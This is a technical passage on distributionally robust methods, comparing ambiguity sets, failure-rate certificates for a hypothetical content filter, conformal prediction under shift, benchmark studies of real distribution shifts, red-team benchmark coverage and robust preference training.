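A structured set protects only against the shifts its author thought of. If the filter's owner had grouped requests by topic, and Welsh speakers made up the same share of requests on every topic, the filter would fail on 1% of requests in each group and the certificate would be 1%. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure is misleadingly optimistic if the specified shifts leave out important real ones.

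Someone who foresees an event may still name the wrong mechanism. An analyst who expected the retailer's promotion to matter would probably have allowed for a different mix of customers. Duan and colleagues did find a different mix, but they also found that the effect of one of the main predictors had changed direction. Before the promotion, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, and afterwards they were less likely to. Conditional shifts like this are common in natural data, as a later section describes.

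Defenders of structured sets can reply that a ball also omits shifts, and that its omissions are harder to see. Few people would guess that none of the four f-divergence balls of radius 0.02 contains a tripling of code requests, but a colleague can read a list of groups and notice that Welsh is missing. Subbaswamy and colleagues' method is a compromise in which the analyst names the variables that may change but not the subpopulations.

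Causal knowledge can also be wrong. Suppose doctors consider age when they order tests, but an analyst models age as an effect of testing. In the resulting set, a change in testing also changes the patients' ages, which no hospital policy could do. Thams and colleagues point out that their calculation still gives a worst-case loss, but for shifts that don't correspond to any real change in policy. Their method requires the analyst to model only the steps that may change, while Felekis and colleagues need the whole causal graph. Felekis and colleagues also treat the model of the original population as correct, so their certified intervals don't account for errors in it.

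A more practical difficulty with Group DRO is that every training case needs a group label. Several methods estimate the labels instead. JTT treats the cases with high losses under an ordinary model as a stand-in for the neglected groups, while SSA infers the groups using a limited validation set. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was 83.8% and 81.5% for JTT, 89.0% and 89.8% for SSA, and 90.6% and 89.3% for Group DRO with full labels. On these two datasets, SSA therefore did about as well as Group DRO without full labels.

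Waterbirds and CelebA both involve a misleading association, such as the one between water birds and water. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also covers three other problems: a rare label, a rare attribute, and an attribute missing from the training data. It compares 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, using more than 10,000 trained models. Existing methods improved accuracy in the worst group for misleading associations and rare labels, but improved it little or not at all for the other two problems. When an attribute is missing, the training data contain no examples of it for a method to give more weight.

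Welsh is a rare attribute in the filter's data. The filter's owner can certify a limit of 4.8% for any mix of the two languages, but this benchmark gives little reason to expect that robust training will lower that limit.

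## Four deployment shifts and the sets that contain them

Each kind of ambiguity set looks best on the sort of change that inspired it. A fairer comparison tests them all on the same shifts. In testing, the filter's scores follow the standard normal curve, and it fails on the 1% of requests that score 2.326 or more. Four things might happen after launch:

- Drift: every score rises by 0.015.
- New mix: requests that score above 1 become 30% more common, and the rest become rarer in proportion.
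- Attack: a new style of attack, which always scores exactly 10, makes up 0.5% of traffic.
- Heavy tails: the scores keep mean 0 and variance 1 but follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal curve.

The table shows how far each shift is from the normal curve and whether a set of radius 0.02 contains it. It uses the unrestricted forms of total variation and reversed KL, which allow new cases. It omits structured sets because each contains whichever shifts its author listed.

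| Set | Drift | New mix | Attack | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.0001, in | 0.008, in | infinite, out | 0.072, out |
| Chi-squared | 0.0002, in | 0.017, in | infinite, out | infinite, out |
| Reversed KL | 0.0001, in | 0.007, in | 0.005, in | 0.056, out |
| Total variation | 0.006, in | 0.048, out | 0.005, in | 0.141, out |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.015, in | 0.086, out | 0.050, out | 0.145, out |
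| Exact mean and variance | out | out | out | in |
| True failure rate | 1.04% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

Most of these distances can be calculated in one line. For two normal curves with the same spread, KL is half the squared gap between their means, so drift gives 0.015²/2. In the new mix, the density ratio is 1.3 for the 15.9% of requests that score above 1 and 0.943 for the rest. Total variation is the increase in the share of requests scoring above 1, from 15.9% to 20.6%. Probability moves only upwards, so the Wasserstein distance is the rise in the average score, 0.086. The attack moves 0.5% of the probability by about 10 points, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.05. Chi-squared is infinite for heavy tails because the Laplace tails thin out so much more slowly than the normal ones that the average squared density ratio is infinite.

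For these four shifts, distance is a poor guide to harm. The shift to heavy tails nearly doubles the failure rate without changing the mean or variance, and no ball of radius 0.02 contains it. The exact moment set contains it but excludes the drift, which is almost harmless. A Gelbrich set of radius 0.02 contains both shifts, since it allows small changes in the moments and does not otherwise restrict the distribution's shape.

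Reversed KL does best in this comparison, containing three of the four shifts and limiting the failure rate to 4.4%. Other sets could contain as many shifts with a larger radius, but their limits on the failure rate would be weaker. A total variation ball of radius 0.15 contains all four shifts but only limits the failure rate to 16%, and a Wasserstein ball of the same radius limits it to 17%.

All four true failure rates are below 2.4%, the lowest limit that any of these sets gives, so every limit holds. When a shift is outside a set, that set's limit holds only by luck. If the attack grew to 3% of traffic, the filter would fail on 4.0% of requests, more than the KL limit of 3.6%. At 5% of traffic, it would fail on 6.0%, more than the Wasserstein limit of 5.5%.

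### What the centre changes

So far the centre has been a smooth curve that describes the test data perfectly, but many analysts use the recorded scores themselves as the centre. An f-divergence ball around recorded scores can't contain a continuous distribution unless it contains every distribution, so all four f-divergence balls of radius 0.02 now exclude both drift and the original normal curve. The exact moment set now excludes even the heavy-tailed distribution, because that distribution has mean 0 and the sample's mean will be something like 0.01.

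Only the Wasserstein ball can still contain drift, and only with enough data. On average, a sample of n scores is about 1.29/√n from the normal curve that produced it. With 100 scores that distance is 0.13, far more than the radius. With a million scores it falls to 0.0013, so by the triangle inequality drift is typically at most about 0.016 from the sample. Under the Wasserstein distance of order infinity, however, drift is infinitely far from any sample, because normal scores have no maximum and a sample always does.

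Fitting a smooth model fills the gaps between the recorded scores but introduces a different error. Suppose the test scores followed the Laplace distribution and an analyst fitted a normal curve with the correct mean and variance. The last column of the table would give the distance from the model to the test distribution. Every distance-based set of radius 0.02 would exclude the population that the tester sampled, even if nothing changed in deployment, and collecting more scores would not help.

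### Converting one distance into another

A bound on one distance sometimes gives a bound on another. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most √(KL/2). It is reasonably tight for individual shifts, giving 0.063 for the new mix when the true value is 0.048. It is much less useful for certificates. A KL ball of radius 0.02 lies inside a total variation ball of radius 0.1, but the larger ball allows any tenth of the probability to shift to failures, which raises the limit on the failure rate from 3.6% to 11%. No inequality bounds KL divergence using total variation alone, since the attack has a total variation of 0.005 and an infinite KL divergence.

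A better conversion uses the fact that KL is at most log(1 + chi-squared), which never exceeds chi-squared. Every chi-squared ball therefore lies inside the KL ball of the same radius, so the KL limit of 3.6% also covers every distribution in the chi-squared ball.

Total variation and Wasserstein distance are linked because total variation is the transport cost when every move has a price of 1. The best plan under that price moves a share of the probability equal to the total variation, and no move can be longer than the diameter, the greatest distance between two possible cases. So

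Wasserstein distance of order 1 ≤ diameter × total variation.

If scores run from −4 to 10, the diameter is 14. For the attack, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.07, which is fairly close to the true distance of 0.05 because the attack moves probability a long way. For drift, the bound is 0.084 and the true distance is 0.015. The inequality is too loose to give a useful certificate. A total variation ball of radius 0.02 fits inside a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.28, but the limit for the Wasserstein ball is 26%, compared with 3% for the total variation ball. If scores have no maximum, the inequality gives no bound. The reverse conversion needs a minimum distance between distinct cases. Without one, moving every recorded score by 0.001 can change total variation from 0 to 1.

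In *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use an inequality closer to what the filter's owner needs. If the density of the scores under P never exceeds L, the probability that a score falls below any given threshold changes by at most √(2LW), where W is the order-1 Wasserstein distance. The normal density peaks at about 0.40, so with a radius of 0.02 the probability can change by up to 12.6 percentage points. This limits the failure rate to 13.6%, whereas the exact limit is 5.5%. The inequality is loose because it has to hold for every threshold, including one at the peak of the density, where a small change in scores moves the most requests across the threshold.

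Xu and colleagues prefer this bound to total variation, which does not depend on where two distributions differ. Moving 2% of requests from −1 to 0 produces the same total variation as moving them from 2 to 3, but only the second move makes the filter fail. They use the bound mainly to guide training, where looseness matters less because the aim is to reduce the distance, not to certify a number.

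Conversions are most useful for proving that a shift belongs to a set. If the owner knows that at most 0.1% of traffic has changed and that scores stay within a range of 14, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.014. The shift is therefore inside the ball of radius 0.02, and the owner can use that ball's limit.

### Combining movement with replacement

Real deployments may combine small changes to most cases with large changes to a few. Suppose every ordinary request becomes 0.2 points harder and the attack also occurs. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.249, and an order-1 ball large enough to contain this shift guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 24%, while the true rate is 2.2%. The bound is loose because the ball limits only the average movement. A radius large enough to cover the small change to every ordinary request also allows distributions that concentrate the movement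 on borderline requests and push them over the threshold.

A Lévy–Prokhorov set has two budgets. It contains Q if some transport plan from P to Q moves at most a share ρ of the probability further than a distance ε. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that this is the same as building Q in two steps:

1. Move every case by up to ε.
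2. Take a share of up to ρ of the resulting probability and put it anywhere.

The set reduces to a total variation ball when ε = 0, since only replacement remains, and to an order-infinity Wasserstein ball when ρ = 0, since only movement remains. According to Kuhn and colleagues, such sets first appeared in robust optimization in 2006.

The worst case is easy to calculate when failure means exceeding a threshold. Every score rises by ε, and then a share ρ of the successes become failures, so the limit is the share of test scores above 2.326 − ε, plus ρ. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.005, the set contains the combined shift. Its limit is 1.67% + 0.5%, or about 2.2%, which is almost exactly the true rate.

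That accuracy comes from choosing both budgets to match the shift. With ε and ρ both at 0.02, the set contains drift and the attack but neither the new mix nor heavy tails, and its limit is 3.05%. The plain total variation ball of radius 0.02 contains the same two shifts with a limit of 3.0%, so the extra budget doesn't help for these small changes around a smooth centre. It helps when the general movement is larger or the centre is a raw sample. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball around enough recorded scores can contain a normal distribution, because moving the scores fills the gaps between them and replacing some of them covers the tails beyond the highest and lowest.

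### Prediction intervals under these sets

Conformal prediction fits these sets well because its guarantee also concerns a threshold. Suppose a model predicts journey times, and a developer wants intervals that contain the true time on 90% of trips. With no shift, the interval extends on each side of the prediction by roughly the 90th percentile of the calibration errors. Aolaritei and colleagues show that, if the distribution of errors may shift within a Lévy–Prokhorov set, the worst-case 90th percentile is

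the (90% + ρ) quantile of the old errors, plus ε.

With ε = 2 minutes and ρ = 0.02, the developer takes the 92nd percentile and adds two minutes. With 1,000 calibration trips, a correction for sampling raises the percentile to 92.2 and guarantees at least 90% coverage.

Adding ε to the width fully makes up for the movement, so coverage doesn't fall. Replacement, however, can put errors beyond any finite width, so an interval set at the 92nd percentile may cover only 90% of trips. If ρ reaches 10%, no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

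The developer may know how much the data can change but not how much the errors can. If the error changes by at most k for each unit of change in the data, moving the data by ε moves the errors by at most kε. Aolaritei and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and photographs by adding noise to every pixel and changing up to 5% of the labels. Standard conformal prediction fell further below its 90% target as the changes grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov method stayed above it. Estimating k from the data gave a very loose bound, so they used k = 2, which was enough in these tests. The coverage they achieved is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

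They also ran a test on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, using pictures from cameras in new places. Among the settings of ε and ρ that reached 90% coverage, the tightest gave about seven possible labels out of 182. Finding those settings required the correct labels for the new photographs, so the test shows that a suitable ambiguity set exists, but not that anyone could have chosen it beforehand.

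A second weakness is that the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the developer has only one. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) strengthen the guarantee so that, with confidence 1 − β, the developer's calibration set gives at least the target coverage. Their method raises the percentile by a further √(log(1/β)/(2n)). With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, this adds 3.4 points, so the journey-time model would use the 95.4th percentile plus two minutes.

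They compared the two guarantees on photographs with added noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity, after calibrating on clean ones. They chose ε and ρ so that Aolaritei and colleagues' method would reach 90% average coverage at the mildest level. With mild motion blur, that method averaged 90.7% coverage, but only 74.5% of the calibration sets reached 90%. Under the stronger method all of them did, and the typical answer grew from 2.5 to 6.8 possible labels out of 1,000. The stronger guarantee held at the two mildest levels for all three kinds of corruption and failed as severity increased, as expected once a shift falls outside its ambiguity set. Standard conformal prediction fell to 50% coverage under the heaviest noise.

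Long and colleagues also tried to handle sampling error the Wasserstein way, by adding a margin to the threshold and leaving the percentile alone. Certifying the margin requires a known lower limit on the density of the errors. This requirement excludes the normal curve, because its density falls towards zero. With a margin chosen by hand, the method returned all 1,000 labels in 34% of the mild-blur trials, because the margin pushed the threshold past the highest possible error score.

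### Contamination sets

The attack leaves 99.5% of the traffic as it was and adds something new. Peter Huber's contamination model, from 1964, describes exactly this kind of change:

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR,

where R can be any distribution. The worst R puts all its probability on the case with the highest loss, so the worst-case risk is (1 − ρ) times the ordinary risk plus ρ times the highest possible loss. For the filter at ρ = 0.02, this is 2.98%.

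Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) relate this set to two others in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. Trimming, which removes a share ρ of P, is the familiar cap on the density ratio, set at 1/(1 − ρ). In the worst case it removes only successes, so the filter's limit is 1.02%. A total variation ball allows both adding and removing cases, so its limit is 3.0%. An owner who expects new attacks but no loss of existing traffic can therefore use the contamination set instead of the total variation ball, though the gain for this filter is tiny.

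The drawback of the contamination set is that it is much narrower. It contains only shifts in which every case keeps at least 1 − ρ of its old probability. The new mix makes most requests 5.7% rarer, so it needs ρ = 0.057, and heavy tails need 0.35. Drift is outside the set for every ρ below 1, because moving a normal curve to the right makes extremely low scores rarer by an unlimited factor. At ρ = 0.02, the attack is the only one of the four shifts in the set.

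When losses have no maximum, the worst-case risk is infinite for any positive ρ. For a shop that pays for every unit of unmet demand, even a 1% chance of arbitrarily large demand makes the guarantee useless. Chen and colleagues respond by restricting the contamination to a "bulk" region that holds most of the data:

1. They use part of the data to fit a measure of how unusual a case is, such as its distance from the mean.
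2. They use the rest to choose a cutoff, so that with high confidence the region inside it holds at least a stated share of the source distribution.
3. They restrict both the centre and the replaced cases to that region.

The worst-case risk is then finite and quick to compute. Step 2 needs at least 738 data points to certify with 95% confidence that a region holds 95% of the distribution.

This remedy excludes the kind of case that makes contamination sets attractive. The restricted set does not contain an attack that scores 10, because that score lies far outside the bulk of a standard normal distribution. Chen and colleagues' full certificate covers such cases with a separate term, but that term assumes a limit on how heavy the tail of the losses will be in deployment. The analyst can't confirm that assumption or determine the true ρ from the test data. ρ must also cover errors in the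 centre. If the centre is off by 2% and the contamination is 3%, the analyst needs a ρ of about 0.05.

The restricted set did well as a training method in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It reduced average error by 14% compared with Wasserstein training for a model of Californian house prices that was trained in the east of the state and tested in the west. They also added contamination to Group DRO so that the set would allow for some changes that the groups miss. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, accuracy in the worst of 16 groups was 2.2% with ordinary training, 45.6% with Group DRO and 51.6% with the combined set. The combined set also had higher average accuracy than Group DRO, 82.8% against 77.0%, but its accuracy in the worst group was only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

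## Do measured deployment shifts fall inside these sets?

Drift, a new mix, an attack and heavy tails are easy to place inside or outside a set because they have exact formulas. For real deployments we have only samples, often with dozens of variables, and the distance between the distributions behind two such samples is hard to estimate. A sample can still show that a shift is too large for a set. If any event becomes more than two percentage points more or less common, the shift falls outside the total variation ball of radius 0.02 around the original distribution. Similarly, the KL divergence between two distributions is at least the divergence calculated from the probabilities of any single event and its complement.

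*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) provides the numbers for such a test. It collects 15 prediction tasks from health, finance, education, public policy and voting. In each task, models are trained on some groups and tested on a different one, such as people from another region. The table uses only the share of cases with the outcome being predicted, in the training and test groups.

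| Predicted outcome | How the new group differs | Share with the outcome, old and new | Total variation is at least | KL is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has public health insurance | Disability status | 22.4%, 63.6% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Home loan repayment | Estimated credit risk | 25.5%, 56.9% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of hospital stay | 1.2%, 7.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region | 32.1%, 39.8% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
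| Unemployment | Education | 3.4%, 5.2% | 0.018 | 0.004 |

By this test, 14 of the 15 shifts lie outside a total variation ball of radius 0.02, and seven lie outside a KL ball of that radius. The others may be outside too, since the probability of some other event may have changed more. If the records include the variable that separates the groups, such as disability, then every new record has a value of that variable that never occurs under P, so the KL divergence is infinite.

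A larger ball could contain some of these shifts, but its limit on the error would be weak. On the insurance task, CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, misclassified 18.6% of people in the old groups and 31% in the new group. For a total variation ball of radius 0.41, the limit is about 60%.

Gardner and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which strong models lose accuracy. Where there was no obvious way to divide the data, they chose one that caused a large drop in accuracy. Their collection therefore shows that such shifts happen, but not how often.

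### Splitting a drop in performance

These minimum distances do not show what changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs. Its predictions are right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy could be lower in Maryland because more people there have employment that is hard to predict (covariate shift), or because similar people have different chances of employment in the two states (conditional shift).

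The two explanations can only be compared on kinds of people who are common in both states. The method therefore builds a shared distribution:

1. Train a classifier on equal numbers of old and new cases to tell them apart from their inputs.
2. Weight each old case by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. Inputs that are common in both samples then count most.
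3. Calculate the average loss on the old data, the reweighted old data, the reweighted new data and the new data, in that order.

The first change in loss comes from familiar cases becoming more or less common. The second comes from conditional shift, because the input distribution is the same and only the outcomes differ. The third comes from inputs that were rare or absent in the old data.

Suppose 10% of the filter's requests are hard in testing and 30% are hard in deployment. The filter fails on 0.5% of easy requests in both settings. It fails on 5.5% of hard requests in testing and 10.5% in deployment, because users have found a phrasing that gets past it more often. Its overall failure rate is therefore 1.0% in testing and 3.5% in deployment. In the shared distribution, 16% of requests are hard, which gives an overall rate of 1.3% using the testing failure rates and 2.1% using the deployment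 ones. Conditional shift therefore accounts for 0.8 of the 2.5 added percentage points.

That figure depends on which mix is used for the comparison. Conditional shift would account for 0.5 points on the testing mix and 1.5 on the deployment mix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* reports that its broad conclusions changed little under other reasonable definitions of the shared distribution.

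Each component's share of the drop in performance also differs from its share of the distance. In this example the KL divergence is 0.160, of which the new mix contributes 0.154 and the conditional shift 0.006. If the mix had stayed the same and only the phrasing had spread, the divergence would be 0.002, well within a radius of 0.02. A set that allows only covariate shift would exclude that change at any radius.

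### Which kind of shift does the damage

The largest study of these questions is *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025). It used natural shifts from eight tabular datasets, which gave 172 pairs of source and target distributions, and tested 45 methods on them in 90,000 configurations. Conditional shift was the most common kind of shift.

In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides on an earlier stage of the same work, Namkoong reports that conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of the 169 pairs with a significant loss of performance. Models often tolerate a change in inputs, so this sample of harmful shifts probably contains more conditional shift than a random sample of deployments would. The team also looked specifically for conditional shift because earlier benchmarks had implicitly concentrated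 on covariate shift, as Liu, Wang and colleagues had complained in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*.

Across TableShift's tasks, accuracy fell more when the outcome's overall share changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). The loss had no clear relation to Gardner and colleagues' measures of covariate and conditional shift. But their measure of conditional shift compares a neural network's internal responses to the old and new inputs without using the outcomes, so it can't detect a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. A change in the outcome's share can also result from either kind of shift, so this finding does not contradict Wang and colleagues'.

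Some conditional shifts are covariate shifts in a variable missing from the model's inputs. When a model trained to predict income in California was used in Puerto Rico, the relationship between the inputs and income changed most in occupations that depend on language. The data had no language variables, and adding them improved performance in Puerto Rico. In the West Virginia example, the missing variable was education.

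*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) studies 7,650 shifts between places. Its method encodes each record with a language model and can add background information to make up for missing variables. The paper's premise is that, under conditional shift, the old data may contain little information about the new distribution. If so, an analyst with only the old data has no good basis for choosing which conditional shifts to include in an ambiguity set.

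### What robust training achieved

Robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones in Wang and colleagues' tests. To find out why, the team analysed about 10,000 DRO models, varying the model class, the distance, the radius and the method of choosing settings. Namkoong reports that model class mattered most, and that using decision trees mattered far more than the choice of ambiguity set. The set's effect was inconsistent across prediction tasks. According to the 2025 abstract, model class and tuning affected performance more than the set or its radius did.

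One explanation is that DRO training prepared models for the wrong distributions. Namkoong took the worst-case distribution from a DRO model trained on Californian data and tested simple models on it, each trained on data from one state. If the distribution had resembled a real state, that state's model should have predicted it well, but accuracy was low even for the model trained on California.

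The team trained tree-based models to predict who has public health insurance, using the worst-case distribution from a KL ball. This training still improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states, but accuracy across the states as a whole fell a lot.

Gardner and colleagues' earlier experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because DRO and ordinary training were applied to the same type of neural network. Each method's score was its accuracy in the new group as a percentage of the best accuracy that any of 19 methods reached. CatBoost averaged 99.4%, the ordinary network 96.1%, and DRO, with chi-squared and CVaR sets, 93.2%.

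The average makes DRO look more consistently harmful than it was. DRO beat the ordinary network on five tasks, lost on five and tied on five. Most of the difference in the average comes from two tasks. DRO's accuracy was 41.6% against the ordinary network's 58.3% in predicting high blood pressure, and 43.1% against 53.8% for home loans. Both of DRO's figures are exactly what a model would score by always predicting the outcome that was more common in the old groups. That suggests training failed on these tasks, regardless of whether the ambiguity set was a good one. On the other tasks DRO made little difference, as one would expect from Hu and colleagues' theorems about f-divergence sets and classification.

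Group DRO did no better than the ordinary network in the new groups, averaging 79.1% accuracy against 79.5% on the nine tasks where both ran. Gardner and colleagues report that robust methods narrowed the gap between old and new groups only by losing accuracy on the old ones. Even that narrowing is doubtful for Group DRO, because the ordinary network's overall average includes a tenth task, predicting pupils' answers at new schools, which had the largest drop. On the nine shared tasks, both methods lost about four points.

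Some evidence supports sets that specify what may change. Namkoong's team also tried sets that let only a few variables shift, including one for a move from Nebraska to Louisiana in which the relationship between insurance and income had changed most. Results varied greatly with the variables chosen. But the team identified the most changed variables by comparing source and target data, which a developer usually can't do before launch.

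### Sites that ran the same experiment

If conditional shift is common and outcomes arrive late, predicting its size from the inputs would help. *Beyond Reweighting* tests whether this can be done, with data from two projects in which social scientists repeated the same experiments in many places. The projects cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

For each pair of sites, the researchers used all the data from the first site but only the participants' characteristics from the second. They built an interval that should contain the second site's result and checked whether it did. Intervals built by assuming no shift missed the result too often. Reweighting the first site's participants to match the second's in characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology did not solve the problem. The paper also cites Lu and colleagues' finding that changes in participants'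 characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites in welfare-to-work experiments.

On a standardized scale, the conditional shift between two sites was often smaller than the covariate shift. The observed covariate shift could therefore serve as a rough upper limit on the unobserved conditional shift, even though correcting for the covariate shift did not remove the conditional shift.

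The proposed explanation is that many small, unrelated chance influences make one site differ from another. One laboratory recruits in a different season, another has a noisier room, and none of these influences dominates. They affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike, so the shift in the recorded ones indicates how much to expect in the rest. Intervals based on this rule contained the new result about as often as they should and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

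This suggests a way to set the radius for conditional shift in sets like Ai and Ren's. But the evidence comes from laboratories that were trying to copy one another. The paper warns that the rule may fail if, for example, one study recruits students and another only middle-aged people. It would fail badly for the phrasing that lowers the filter's weak spot to 2, because the scores stay the same, so the rule would predict no conditional shift.

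### What people type

Language models receive text, which has no short list of variables to compare. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the English prompts by time, type of user and place, which gave 192 combinations of old and new prompts.

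MAUVE measures the overlap between two samples of prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, by grouping similar prompts and comparing how often each group occurs in each sample. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. Samples from different times averaged 0.54, those from different types of user about 0.61, and those from different places only 0.05.

MAUVE scores can't be converted into the radius of a KL ball. MAUVE compares P and Q with mixtures of the two. A mixture that contains a share λ of P gives every case at least λ times its probability under P, so the KL divergence of P from the mixture is at most log(1/λ). This bound holds even if P and Q don't overlap, in which case no KL ball around P contains Q.

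Seegmiller and Preum then trained 81 models on old prompts, starting from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each combination they also trained an "oracle" version on prompts from the same period, type of user or place as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better answer.

| What separates old and new prompts | Overlap (MAUVE) | Oracle wins | Old-prompt model wins |
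|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline loss rate, an average of 73%, is the share of these contests that the oracle won. It doesn't mean that the models became 73% worse or failed on 73% of prompts. A judge who slightly preferred the oracle's answer every time would produce a loss rate of 100%.

Overlap was a poor predictor of how often the old-prompt model lost. Prompts from different types of user overlapped more than prompts from different times, but the model lost twice as often in the user-type comparisons. This may be partly because both models could learn from the earliest months in the time comparisons, but learned from separate groups in the user-type comparisons. Within the time comparisons, however, overlap fell and losses rose as the delay grew.

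The oracle may also have had an advantage specific to these data. Heavy users often sent variations on one template, so a model trained on prompts from the same group could learn the templates of the people who supplied the test prompts. The results are most relevant to small models that a company adapts to its own customers. They do not show how a general-purpose model, trained on a much wider range of text, performs with new users.

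### Red-team prompts and ordinary queries

Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, often use standard collections of prompts, such as AdvBench or HarmBench, rather than prompts from real users. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared these two collections with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations.

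Kaur found that the benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to real queries was about a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so using both doesn't amount to sampling a common deployment distribution.

The similarity figures are stronger evidence that the benchmarks are narrow than that they are far from real queries. Prompts on one theme will always resemble each other more than they resemble a mixture of recipes, homework and computer code, even if that mixture includes the theme. The real queries also represent ordinary use rather than attacks, and AdvBench may closely resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intended. Kaur accepts this limit and notes that there seems to be no large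 public collection of real attacks that could settle the matter. A developer who can replay its own traffic has better evidence, and a later section covers that method.

Kaur's central point, which does not depend on measurement, is that a clean test result puts no limit on the deployment failure rate without an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions. A model can pass the test and fail almost every user if it fails only on a type of prompt that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of deployment. An ambiguity set is one assumption that links the two distributions. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, and the prompts are independent draws from P, the failure rate under P is at most 0.57% with 95% confidence. If deployment also lies within 0.02 of P in total variation, its failure rate is at most 2.57% with the same confidence. Kaur's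 comparison does not support a radius that small for ordinary traffic.

### Must a worst case look realistic?

Defenders of robust methods can answer one of these criticisms by pointing out that a worst-case bound covers every distribution in the set, so the worst one need not resemble any real target. For example, the filter's worst case under Wasserstein movement is implausible, but the 5.5% limit still holds for a small, uniform drift in difficulty.

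Simulations by Li and colleagues give this reply some support. Once the radius exceeded the true shift, DRO did better than robust satisficing, a related method whose guarantee still weakens as the shift grows. When the radius was much larger, however, guarding against so many distributions hurt performance more than it helped.

The defenders can also question how the methods were judged. Gardner and colleagues chose every method's settings by its accuracy on the old groups, which favours less robust settings. And a method that improves results for the worst state but lowers the average has done what its users wanted. But Namkoong found DRO unreliable even for the worst state, so this second defence applies to only some of the results.

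The reply is stronger for certificates than for training. An unrealistic worst case makes a certificate's limit too high but leaves it valid, whereas training against one lowers the model's accuracy on likely cases. Even a valid limit may be of little use, as the replication sites show. Worst-case intervals there contained the new results but were too wide, and the researchers had to use the data to set the strength of the worst case.

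The reply also assumes that the deployment distribution is in the set. The tabular benchmarks did not test certificates by fixing a set in advance, calculating its limit on the error rate, and then checking whether the deployment error was within the limit and whether the deployment distribution was in the set. The employment model shows why both checks matter. Its error rate was 30% in West Virginia, so a KL ball of radius 0.02 gives a limit of 39.4%. The error rate in Maryland was 39%, which is within the limit, but the change in error rate alone contributes 0.018 to the divergence. Maryland is in the ball only if all the other differences between the two states, including their residents' ages, education and jobs, add no more than 0.002.

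## Changing the set in language-model preference training

Wang and colleagues found that, on tabular data, the ambiguity set mattered less than the type of model. Researchers can run a similar test in language-model preference training by keeping the model fixed and changing only the set. In this training, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the replies they choose. Later users may send different prompts or prefer different replies, and robust versions of preference training are meant to prepare the model for these shifts.

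Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the annotators' choices into a loss in four steps.

1. Assume that each reply has a hidden reward, and that an annotator prefers reply a to reply b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).
2. Suppose the developer wants the model π with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training. That model gives each reply the probability π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
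3. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels from the difference in their rewards. That difference is the margin m = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)).
4. If the annotator chose a, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Training lowers it by making chosen replies more likely, and rejected ones less likely, than they were under the reference.

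### Two uses of KL

Robust DPO uses KL for two different purposes. The penalty in step 2 compares two models' replies to the same prompt and keeps the trained model close to its reference. A KL ambiguity set compares two distributions of preference data, in which each example consists of a prompt, two replies and a choice. It limits how far future users are assumed to differ from the annotators.

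Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one, but only half of later users do. For that pair of replies, the KL divergence between the old and new choices is 0.22, regardless of how the model behaves. A model identical to its reference would have a KL penalty of zero but would still be unprotected against this shift. Raising β keeps the model closer to its reference but adds no distributions to the ambiguity set.

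The KL penalty and the KL ball are easy to confuse because they lead to similar formulas. The penalty multiplies a reply's probability by exp(reward/β), which makes rewarded replies more common. The worst distribution in the ball multiplies a comparison's probability by exp(loss/λ), which makes comparisons the model handles badly more common.

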